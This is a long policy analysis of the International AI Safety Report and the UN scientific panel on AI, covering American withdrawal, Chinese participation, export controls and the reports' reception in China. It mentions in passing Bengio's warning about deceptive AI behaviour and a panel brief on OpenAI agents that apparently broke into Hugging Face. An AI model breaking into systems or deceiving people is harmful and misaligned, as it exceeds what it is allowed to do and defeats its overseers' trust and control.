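Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined the panel despite their government's vote. Kumar is a professor at the University of Minnesota who works on AI, data mining and high-performance computing. Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado, studies how AI can capture the meaning of words in complex sentences. The IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* counts them as two "nominations" for the United States, but it uses that word for other countries too, so it isn't evidence that Washington put them forward.

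Kumar and Palmer can't speak for the US government or make up for its opposition. But their presence is relevant to the argument about influence, because the United States has as many members as China.

### The American seat on the Safety Report

The US government left the Safety Report much more quietly. It had nominated a member of the report's advisory panel from the beginning, and both of its known nominees worked at the Department of Commerce.

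| | US nominee |
|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce |
| Full edition, January 2025 | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce |
| Advisory panel list, July 2025 | Abby Warren, deputy general counsel for AI and technology, Department of Commerce |
| Full edition, February 2026 | None |

Commerce also administers American export controls on advanced chips. The contributor lists give only Khan's department, so they do not show whether he worked on the controls.

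The January 2025 edition, from the month Trump returned to office, still listed Khan as the nominee. By 4 July the UK government was listing Warren instead. The new administration therefore probably chose her, which would mean it did not set out to leave the Safety Report as soon as it took over.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists 29 countries that nominated someone for it, down from 30 a year earlier. The United States is the only country on the earlier list that is missing from the new one. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, confirmed in February that Washington had declined to back it, though he said it had given feedback on earlier versions. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment.

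The loss of the American nominee probably made little difference to the text, though Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". Nine of the 33 writers on the 2026 edition worked at American universities, as did seven of the 24 senior advisers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and IBM were among the companies that reviewed the draft. The United States has several company reviewers but no government nominee, while China has a government nominee but no company reviewers from the mainland.

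Washington gave up a formal way to comment on drafts. It also has no panel member to share the findings at home, which the UK government expected every member to do.

The Chinese government is a nominating party to the Safety Report, but the American government no longer is because it withdrew. The withdrawal gave China no new powers. Backing the report does not mean endorsing its findings, so Washington could have remained a backer and still disagreed with them.

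### Was China the reason?

No American official is known to have cited China's presence as a reason for leaving the Safety Report. The best evidence that it was a reason is Lovelace's speech, in which she objected to authoritarian influence at the UN in the same month that the 2026 edition came out. But she was talking about the UN, where China has far more ways to exert influence than in the Safety Report.

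The timing also counts against the idea that Zeng's presence led the United States to withdraw. He had sat on the advisory panel since the first edition, and the United States had kept its own nominee on the panel under two presidents. There is no sign that anything about his presence changed between July 2025 and February 2026.

General American policy explains the withdrawal better. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in September 2025, before Guterres had named anyone to the UN panel. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. A government that was leaving international bodies on other subjects and was wary of any international authority over AI had reason enough to take its name off an international report.

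The content of the report may have mattered too. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from frontier AI, while the Trump administration prefers to talk about growth. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Given that outlook, the administration might well have decided not to sign after reading drafts about biological weapons and loss of control. Bengio's account, in which the Americans gave feedback first and refused later, fits this explanation, but it fits a decision based on general policy equally well.

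China is still part of the explanation, because rivalry with China is part of the general policy. Lovelace said the United States would support "like-minded nations", and Helberg promoted partnerships among free-market economies at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains, where the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Tanner and colleagues do not mention scientific assessment among Pax Silica's activities, so the group does not replace the assessment work that Washington gave up.

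However, the US government has been willing to deal with Beijing directly. By October 2026 the two countries had what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. Washington can negotiate the terms of such a deal and refuse any it dislikes, but it had no such control over the UN panel's membership or the Safety Report's text. This suggests that Washington objects more to international bodies it cannot control than to working with China.

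### The American position since July 2026

The United States still attends UN meetings on AI but opposes any move towards UN governance. Lovelace called the Global Dialogue an overreach in February, but in July the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the first one. She talked about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty.

The differences were sharper in September, when world leaders met in New York. Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this with Xi Jinping's position. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) said that China did not oppose international oversight within the UN.

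On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The heads of two leading American developers asked governments to act. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for common standards for testing models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed and said his country would seek a single set of global safety standards when it chaired the G20 in 2027. Kratsios replied that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*.

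He also said international dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. His position on governance had not changed, but his tone was a little softer than in 2025, since he objected to where the talks might lead and not to the talks themselves.

More countries sided with Washington in November, when a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft about AI governance. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and addressed support for the scientific panel and the Dialogue. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Japan, Norway and Switzerland also voted against it, and the European Union complained that the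 draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had properly begun.

The vote partly supports Lovelace's warning, because Russia had used the Assembly to try to shape the arrangements around the panel against the wishes of most rich democracies. But Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Mexico voted for the draft but still asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Many governments that had declined to join the United States in opposing the panel in February opposed a Russian text about it nine months later.

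## Whether rivalry and export controls limited the Chinese role

China nominated a member for every edition of the Safety Report and has as many members of the UN panel as the rules allow. Rivalry with the United States could still have limited the Chinese role in four ways:

- **Exclusion:** governments could have kept Chinese scientists out of particular seats.
- **Legal risk:** American rules could have made others afraid to work with a listed Chinese organisation.
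- **Evidence:** restrictions on chips and AI models could have left Chinese scientists with less to contribute.
- **Political cost:** taking part could have damaged someone's standing in China or abroad.

China is missing from another international AI safety project, and American sanctions disrupted peer review at a major AI conference. In the Safety Report and the UN panel, the only change that looks like an effect of export controls is the absence of the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, which reviewed the January 2025 edition of the report but not the next one. Even there, export control law does not explain the absence well.

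### American measures and the dates of the reports

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit, so the controls predate both assessments. Later measures went beyond chips. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added 80 organisations from China and several other places to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls.

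In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, The Next Web reported. In November, a new rule extended licensing requirements to advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

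| Date | American measure | The assessments at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips for China | Neither existed |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Two weeks before Bletchley |
| May 2024 | Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences join the Entity List | Interim Safety Report, with Yi Zeng of the academy on its advisory panel |
| January 2025 | Zhipu joins the Entity List | First full Safety Report, with Zhipu among its reviewers |
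| March 2025 | 80 more organisations join the Entity List | Planning of the 2026 edition |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers | Two months before the 2026 edition |
| June 2026 | Pentagon lists Alibaba and Baidu as aiding China's military | Three weeks before the UN panel's first report |
| July 2026 | Pentagon adds Shanghai Jiao Tong University to a list of risky research partners | Three weeks after that report |
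| September 2026 | Distillation accusation | UN panel's first brief, the same month |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | UN panel's second brief, three days later |

The Chinese line-up on the Safety Report barely changed while the US took the earlier measures. The measures from June 2026 onwards came too late to affect any edition published so far, and the last three also came after the UN panel's first annual report. These later measures could still affect the next round.

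### Seats

There is little evidence that anyone kept Chinese scientists out of the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel, and no government is known to have blocked one from either. Britain invited China to Bletchley, and China has had a nominee on the report's advisory panel ever since. For the first two editions, Zeng served on that panel with Saif M. Khan of the US Commerce Department, which runs the Entity List. The UN's limit of two members per nationality restricted both China and the United States.

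China is not part of a related project, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose launch the United States hosted in November 2024. The network brings together public bodies that test advanced models so that they can compare methods and run joint tests. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

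China is not on that list, and the reason has to be inferred. China did not yet have a national institute to send, since its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared only in February 2025. But rivalry is the likelier explanation, because the founders were mostly American allies and partners. Governments that test models for dangerous abilities have more to hide from a rival than scientists who review published papers do.

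The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the network, where it compares testing methods with other members in a group that does not include China. It also helps run the Safety Report, on which a Chinese nominee comments. The 2026 Safety Report lists nine of the institute's staff in its secretariat. This suggests that the sensitivity of the shared material matters more than who is in charge.

### The Zhipu.ai case

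Zhipu.ai, a Beijing company that develops large language models, was one of 14 companies that reviewed the January 2025 edition, and the only one from mainland China. It was an obvious choice because it was the only mainland Chinese company among the original signatories of the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at the May 2024 Seoul summit, the follow-up to Bletchley.

#### The listing

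The US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine affiliates on the Entity List on 16 January 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, said the companies advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It gave no examples. Officials start by presuming they will refuse any application for a licence to supply these companies.

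The headline of Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist* indicates that Zhipu played down the effect on its business. The company also said it had always developed AI to the highest safety standards. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, predicted in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), published the day after the listing, that the listing would probably hurt the company's work with foreigners.

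The listing came too late to affect Zhipu's review of the first full edition, because the writing had finished on 5 December 2024. The UK government published that edition about two weeks after the listing and still thanked Zhipu by name. It may have been too late to remove the acknowledgement, but the government evidently saw no urgent need to hide the connection.

#### Whether the law stood in the way

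American export rules probably allowed Zhipu to review the 2026 draft too. They cover technical information as well as goods, but exempt information that is "published". According to the online regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, an author who intends to make a manuscript public if a publisher accepts it may send it to foreign co-authors, a journal's editors and reviewers, or researchers doing fundamental research.

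The Safety Report does not fit the exemption perfectly because it is not a journal. But it summarises research that is mostly public already, and describing AI's risks is very different from explaining how to make an advanced chip.

The closest precedent involves Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the US Commerce Department added to its Entity List in May 2019. IEEE, a New York-based engineering association that publishes technical journals, restricted Huawei's employees and asked the department how the rules applied to peer review. After the department answered, IEEE announced that Huawei's employees could serve as reviewers and editors. The episode took less than three weeks. IEEE's guidance of 2 June applied to employees of any organisation on the Entity List (IEEE 2019).

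IEEE left the question of private conversations with such employees open, telling members to ask their own lawyers. That summer, Commerce officials took a strict view of private exchanges in committees that write technical standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities* (2020), first posted in August 2019, held that information shared without being made available to the public would not qualify as published. According to a later notice from the bureau, it withdrew the opinion in June 2020 and relaxed the rules for standards work with Huawei, then in September 2022 allowed certain releases for standards work to listed organisations more generally.

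The Safety Report is not a technical standard, so those later permissions do not clearly cover it. A writer at an American university could read Zhipu's comments on a draft with little risk, but it is less certain that the writer could safely explain an unpublished technical method to Zhipu's staff by email. A review need not involve such an exchange, but a cautious lawyer might well advise against the whole arrangement.

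#### Other reasons for its absence

The companies that review the report change between editions. Eleven of the 14 company reviewers of the January 2025 edition returned for the next one. Zhipu, the South African company Lelapa AI and the image library Shutterstock did not, and seven companies joined, including OpenAI. Shutterstock had less reason to take part after the writers dropped copyright from the report. Zhipu was busy preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, where it listed in January 2026.

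Zhipu's listing also cannot explain why no other Chinese company took its place, because the rule named Zhipu and its affiliates rather than the whole Chinese AI industry. A listing doesn't always keep Western researchers away, either. Malcolm Murray, a chapter lead on the 2026 Safety Report, contributed to that year's World Internet Conference report alongside people from Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019.

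The published lists name only the companies that took part, but the secretariat could probably settle the matter by saying which companies it invited. If it invited Zhipu and Zhipu declined, the company or the Chinese government made the choice. If it left Zhipu out because of the listing, this would be the first documented case of export controls reducing China's part in the Safety Report.

### The scientists' institutions

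Five of the Chinese scientists in the two bodies work for Chinese research institutions. None of them needs an American licence to give an opinion or comment on a text. Their employers' status matters mainly because it can make American colleagues nervous.

The Entity List's closest connection to Zeng is through his former employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose institutes the eCFR lists individually. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added the academy's Shanghai microsystems institute in May 2024. The bureau added the academy's space utilization centre in March 2025 and its National Time Service Center that September. All three are separate from Zeng's Institute of Automation, and he remained the Chinese nominee after each addition.

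A Pentagon list is more relevant to researchers. Congress requires the Pentagon to name foreign institutions that it believes could lead to the misuse of US government-funded research. In July 2026 the Pentagon named 130 and advised Americans to use "strict caution" over joint research, funding and data-sharing. Eighty-eight of the institutions are in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*.

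The University of Pittsburgh's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* reproduces the list for the university's own staff. It affects the five scientists' institutions to different degrees:

| Scientist | Institution | Position on the July 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences, then Renmin University | The academy is on it, but his Institute of Automation is not among the affiliates named. Renmin is not on it. |
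| Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | Only the university's Center for International Security and Strategy is on it. |
| Haitao Song | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute | Not on it, but Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which helped to found the institute, is. |
| Jian Wang | Zhejiang Lab | Not on it. |

The list does name the academy's Shenyang Institute of Automation, which is easy to confuse with Zeng's institute in Beijing. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and four units of the academy were new entries on 23 July, according to USC's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* (2026).

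Wang has a different connection to a blacklist, through Alibaba, which founded its cloud business under him. On 13 February 2026, the day after the General Assembly appointed him to the UN panel, the Pentagon named Alibaba as a company that helps the Chinese military. It withdrew the notice within minutes without explanation, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon listed Alibaba again in June, together with Baidu, where Zhang was once president. Wang stayed on the panel and put his name to its report three weeks later. The listing applies to the company, and neither his role in its cloud business nor his present post makes him a listed person.

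### Caution beyond the law

People often avoid contact that the law allows. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, advises its staff to check whether work with an organisation on the Entity List would break export rules. Even when it would not, the laboratory generally declines, and managers must weigh the "reputational or political risk" and approve any exception. The laboratory's *Steps and Considerations for Review of Transactions and Activities with Entities* covers visits, guest lectures, joint research and gifts.

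The Pentagon's research list gives universities a financial reason to be just as careful. From the 2026 fiscal year, the department cannot fund fundamental research that involves a listed institution, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*. Times Higher Education reports that the department has also warned universities that such collaborations could make it harder to win federal funding later. The University of Illinois told its researchers to use "extreme caution" before starting or continuing even informal collaborations.

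The Safety Report's writing team and the UN panel include several people who work at American universities. Some of them may now hesitate to write with a colleague from Shanghai, though this is a guess about the future. None is known to have withdrawn, and the July list came out after both the 2026 edition and the UN panel's first report.

#### What happened at NeurIPS

The best-documented example of excessive caution comes from NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. In March 2026 the California foundation that runs the conference announced that it would not accept papers from organisations under American sanctions. This effectively shut out companies such as Huawei, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*, a Reuters story. The database the organisers used also included the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire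 China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

The NeurIPS organisers had gone further than the law required. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that they apologised and revised the policy on 27 March. The revised policy, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only people and organisations on a much stricter sanctions list, and anyone affiliated with them. Americans may not provide services to anyone on that list, and the conference counts peer review, editing and publishing as services. The Entity List does not impose a general ban on providing services.

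The organisers reversed the policy after four days, but the damage lasted longer. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, had already stopped paying for researchers to attend NeurIPS. It said that papers from the conference would no longer count as research results in its funding programmes. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes the association's complaint that the conference had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The Wire China reported that some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the conference's reviews.

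This dispute shows how export controls could reduce the Chinese role in an assessment even without a rule against Chinese participation. A cautious organiser excludes too many people, a Chinese institution retaliates, and individual scientists then stay away. But the dispute began about seven weeks after the 2026 Safety Report came out, so it cannot have affected who worked on that edition. The UN panel already had its full membership by then, and neither Song nor Wang left.

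### Access to evidence

A shortage of advanced chips can limit the research that assessments rely on, because researchers need computing power to train models and run large tests. It does not prevent anyone from commenting on a draft. China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Export controls surely account for part of that gap, but so does the much larger spending of American companies. No published study shows which findings are missing from either report because a Chinese laboratory lacked chips.

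Restrictions on American models affect Chinese scientists more directly. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. A scientist in São Paulo can pay to test their latest public models, but one in Beijing has to get around the companies' rules or rely on other people's results. Most others in the same role do not face this disadvantage. Its effect is limited, however, because both assessments rest mainly on published research, and a reviewer can judge whether a test was sound without repeating it.

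The distillation dispute may make access harder still. A safety researcher might send a model many thousands of questions to measure how often it gives dangerous answers, and the developer could mistake this for an attempt to copy the model. The accusation of September 2026 gave American companies more reason to block heavy use from China, including for research. There is no documented case of anyone involved in either assessment being blocked this way.

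The best evidence on unreleased models is even less accessible. The American government's testing centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Tanner and colleagues. A presidential order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it. Chinese scientists have no part in these arrangements, but neither do scientists from most of the countries that nominate members to the advisory panel.

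American export controls do not stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from publishing how they test a model internally before release. A company might keep quiet to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment, and one that fears American sanctions has a further reason not to describe what its models can do. Chinese companies have grounds for that fear, because the Commerce Department cited Zhipu's advanced AI research as its reason for listing the company.

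China began to offer an alternative in July 2026, when the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models. Tanner and colleagues mention the launch but report no results. If Chinese developers shared real test data through the initiative, scientists working on both assessments would have new data to use, whatever the US did about chip exports.

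### Limits set in Beijing

Some of the restrictions on Chinese experts come from their own government. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain an executive to gain leverage over Beijing.

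In March 2026 Reuters reported that China had barred two executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country. Regulators were examining whether Manus's $2 billion sale to the American company Meta had broken investment rules. The case did not involve scientific advice, but it would remind anyone at a Chinese AI company that the government treats their knowledge as a national asset.

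Neither rivalry nor export controls are known to have kept any Chinese scientist from taking part in the Safety Report or the UN panel. Contributors to both work mostly remotely, which makes it easier to take part.

Travel may matter more in May 2027, when the Global Dialogue meets in New York. To attend, Song and Wang will need American visas and, in practice, Beijing's approval. Under a 1947 agreement, the United States must let people reach the UN's headquarters on official business, but in 2025 it refused visas to Palestinian officials before the General Assembly. No Chinese member of the panel is known to have been refused a visa.

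China's data rules allow ordinary academic work. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China said that data from academic cooperation could be sent abroad without a security review if it contained no personal information or "important data". Important data is data that could harm national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. A reviewer's comments on a draft would almost never fall into that category.

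A Chinese official could easily class a company's internal safety test results as important data if they show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Such results would also be the most useful to the Safety Report. No public case shows the authorities blocking their transfer to the Safety Report or the UN panel, but a Chinese company's lawyer would probably still advise against sending them. An American company's lawyer might likewise advise against discussing such results with Zhipu.

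The scientists who already take part seem to face little political risk at home. Zeng has warned about superintelligence in the Communist Party's main newspaper, and Song's university celebrated his seat on the UN panel. The risk could be higher for someone who had to criticise a Chinese company or describe police surveillance in a signed text, but neither body requires this, since neither publishes comments or passages under an individual's name.

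## What Chinese participation changed in Beijing

Chinese diplomats have welcomed the UN panel, and scholars in Beijing and Shanghai have used both its report and the International AI Safety Report. Nobody has documented a case in which Chinese officials changed a rule, technical standard or negotiating position because of either report's findings. It is also unclear whether the Chinese scientists' participation brought the reports any readers, since most Chinese accounts of the reports don't mention those scientists.

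### Signs that can be checked

Outsiders can't see whether an official believes a report, but people who trust a report tend to use it in visible ways. The table lists six signs of trust, each with an example of strong evidence and an example of much weaker evidence.

| Sign | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Official endorsement | A ministry publishes the findings or tells other offices to use them | A diplomat welcomes the body that wrote them |
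| Policy documents and standards | The drafters rely on a finding and name its source | The drafters cover the same risk |
| State media coverage | Journalists give Chinese readers the awkward findings too | An agency runs a short story on launch day |
| Translations and launch events | A Chinese institution pays for a translation or hosts a launch | The publisher translates its own report |
| Money | Beijing helps to pay for the work | Chinese experts give their time |
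| Diplomacy | Negotiators settle a point by appealing to the assessment | Negotiators discuss the same subject |

A report's effect also depends on who reads it. Officials write the rules, scholars advise them and argue in public, and companies decide how to test their models. A professor may cite a report for one number even though nobody in the relevant ministry has read it.

### Officials

The Australian government presents the 2026 edition of the Safety Report on its industry department's website, where it names its nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and the Australian groups that contributed. No Chinese ministry appears to have endorsed the report in a similar way or publicised Yi Zeng's role in reviewing it.

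China has kept Zeng on the advisory panel for three editions, and before the second and third its officials could have read the previous one. The United States had the same chance to read them, and it left. Staying is a mild form of approval, but it requires almost nothing of Beijing and doesn't commit it to any of the report's findings.

Officials have praised the UN panel more openly. Ma Zhaoxu welcomed it in September 2025, and China voted for its members in February 2026. The panel had not yet published anything, so Beijing was endorsing only the institution.

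#### Rules and standards

A citation in a Chinese rule or standard would be firmer evidence. The standards committee TC260 issued each version of its AI Safety Governance Framework between four and eight months after an edition of the Safety Report, so each version could have drawn on the findings. No version is known to cite either assessment, but this may not mean much, because Chinese official guides seldom list their sources.

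The framework and the Safety Report cover some of the same dangers, including loss of control. Any competent drafters would have found loss of control in the research literature by 2024, so the overlap cannot show where TC260 got the idea.

#### Money

Neither body's published lists show any Chinese funding. In the preliminary report, the United Nations thanks four donors, none of them Chinese, for money and in-kind support.

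A Fudan University commentary published five days after that report names the same donors and says that developed countries and a few foundations still pay for many bodies meant to serve the global South. It argues that richer countries have a greater responsibility to help, and asks them to share skills and ownership in addition to bringing their own agendas. It does not suggest that China should contribute.

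The United States, Britain and France are not on the list of donors either. China also pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, some of which may reach the panel through the UN's digital office. Still, Xi Jinping offered AI training places to developing countries the month the first report came out. Beijing evidently had money for AI cooperation and preferred to spend it on training.

#### The talks with Washington

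The Chinese and American leaders discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026. After the September meeting, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. In November, in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes China's account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

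Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, added that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, that agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

No public account of either summit appears to credit the Safety Report or the UN panel, and the main subjects all had other origins. The UN panel is not allowed to study military AI, and China and the United States had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October 2023, before the report or the panel existed, China's Global AI Governance Initiative had asked developers to keep AI under human control.

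The incident channel is most closely related to the panel's work. The panel published its first brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, in September, the same month as the summit. But governments could also have learned about rogue agents from the companies and the press.

This silence is poor evidence of Beijing's views in any case. Washington had voted against appointing the UN panel's members and taken its name off the Safety Report. A Chinese negotiator who wanted a deal would have had good reason not to mention the panel or the report, even if he thought highly of them.

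### What state media told their readers

Xinhua published an English story on the UN panel's first report within hours of the launch and a Chinese one in less than a day. Neither story named Jian Wang or Haitao Song. The two versions differ in what they included.

Xinhua's English story, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), draws on the panel's press release. It quotes Yoshua Bengio's warning about deceptive AI behaviour and his statement that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. It also lists the report's seven subject areas, including "human rights, information and democracy".

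Xinhua's Chinese version quotes only António Guterres. It does not mention human rights or democracy, and it describes the possible damage as social, economic and environmental. But it keeps the panel's warning that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks could lead to catastrophe.

The agency story told Chinese readers that AI might be catastrophic but omitted the panel's concern about authoritarian capture. Its cuts are what one would expect if an editor had Beijing's sensitivities in mind, though no single omission proves much, because a story of a few paragraphs has to leave out most of a long report.

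According to the Chinese headline, a UN report calls for better AI governance as soon as possible. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, although it did write that the world needs good governance to gain AI's benefits and limit its risks. Guterres called for speed at the launch, and Xinhua attributed that call to the report as well. The resulting message was close to Xi's call two weeks later for an early agreement on governing AI.

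The Safety Report got a longer article in China Daily, an English-language state newspaper. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, covered a seminar on the 2026 edition at a think tank in Washington. Xu highlighted the finding that China produced 24.2% of notable models in 2024, and named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI among the developers closing the gap with the best closed models.

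Xu's article promoted China, but it also quoted the report's warnings about open-weight models, which are awkward for the companies he had just listed. He noted that China was represented among the report's experts, but he named none of the four from the mainland and instead quoted two of the Western writers.

### Translations and Fu Ying's remarks

The UK government published a Chinese summary of the January 2025 edition, about 20 pages long. It lists Zeng and Kwan Yee Ng in Chinese characters but Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang in Latin letters, though most Chinese readers know them as 姚期智 and 张亚勤. The translation also describes research on general-purpose AI as having in many cases "not yet become scientific content", which is probably meant to be "is not yet settled science".

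The Chinese contributors' names were misspelled, which suggests that no one was trying to use their involvement to win over Chinese readers. The UK government also issued an Arabic summary, so the Chinese one was not a special effort to reach Beijing.

There is also a much longer translation, at 400 pages, which Fu Ying had not finished reading when she joined Bengio for a discussion in Paris on 10 February 2025. Published accounts of the discussion don't say who produced it. It would be some of the best evidence that Beijing took the report seriously if a ministry or state institute commissioned it, but very weak evidence if someone ran the English text through translation software.

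Accounts of the episode differ. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* describes Fu poking fun at the report in front of its chair. Her own account, in Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), leaves out the joke. Its English text says the report "received much attention in China", while the Chinese text says only that it received attention.

Fu also found the report's closing point thought-provoking, that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes. Anyone could agree with that, even if they rejected the chapters on biological weapons and loss of control. The one contested subject she and Bengio discussed was open-source AI, and they disagreed. Fu argued that openness helps people find and fix faults. Bengio was more worried about criminals, though he accepted that outsiders could spot problems more easily in DeepSeek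 than in ChatGPT.

Fu now works at Tsinghua University and does not speak for the government, but few scholars are closer to it. She told the audience that Chinese scientists broadly agreed with their foreign colleagues about AI safety. Yao and Zhang, also at Tsinghua, had just worked on the report she was discussing and would have been good examples, but neither her account nor the article she published later that month mentions them or Zeng.

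### Scholars

A Fudan University research centre that studies how countries govern AI gave the two assessments their warmest reception in China. It has published at least three pieces on them.

The first, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), was a short notice by two research assistants, with a link to a longer article on the messaging service WeChat. It introduced the new edition with the question of whether the world had become safer since the year before. It mentioned the European Union, the OECD and the UN as contributors, but no one from China.

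In July the centre reviewed the UN panel's first report and praised the panel for replacing a contest of opinions with shared evidence and for treating poorer countries as more than buyers of other people's technology. It also credited Song and Wang, and this is the clearest Chinese statement that the Chinese members improved an assessment.

The praise was selective. Fudan gave the American figures for computing power and notable models but not the Chinese ones, which are the second highest on both measures. Among the dangers of concentration, it listed monopoly profits, dependence and cultural sameness but left out authoritarian capture.

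Fudan also named subjects that it thought the panel had not covered enough. One was the geopolitics and export controls affecting the supply of chips and critical minerals, which it listed for early study along with copyright, legal liability for agents and a proposed global fund. The centre would be unlikely to ask the panel to examine American export controls if it thought the panel was a Western instrument. The request suggests that it expects a fair hearing, or at least sees the panel as a useful place to raise a Chinese complaint.

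The third piece, *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), is a long study that the centre prepared for Shanghai's World AI Conference. Yao and colleagues call the January 2025 Safety Report a landmark in cooperation between scientists at a time when governments were paying less attention to safety. They think the science of AI safety could give rival countries a less politically sensitive place to start working together. Western supporters make a very similar case for the report.

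They also use the 2026 edition's estimate that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that the length of such tasks doubled every seven months. They consider the report credible enough to build an argument on this estimate, but they don't simply defer to Bengio. They treat the possibility of conscious AI as a serious risk while noting that he sees the question differently.

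#### What Zeng did with the findings

Advisory panel members are supposed to share the findings at home. The best-documented way Zeng has done this is through the reports he leads for the World Internet Conference. One of these, *为人类共同福祉构建全球人工智能安全与治理体系*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, has 123 numbered notes and cites the January 2025 edition once. It mentions the edition as an example of scientists assessing AI together and does not use any of its findings.

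A single citation is minor promotion, but it reached a useful audience because people from state bodies and Chinese AI companies contributed to the report. The programme's 2026 report also cites the latest edition. Zeng may have done far more in private meetings, but there is no public record of them.

He and his co-authors wanted the UN panel to guide a worldwide effort to explain AI to the public, especially in developing countries, and to support a system for spotting new risks, grading them and warning governments. Experts would discuss routine risks, while the gravest would go to senior political leaders. These proposals go well beyond what the General Assembly asked the panel to do.

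### Companies

Chinese companies show the least evidence of influence. No Chinese developer has publicly said that it changed a test or delayed a model because of either assessment.

Company risk frameworks would be the natural place to look for citations of the Safety Report. The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its framework with Concordia AI, where Ng works, so a citation there would be weak evidence about other developers. A citation from DeepSeek or Moonshot, neither of which has supplied a contributor or reviewer, would be stronger evidence.

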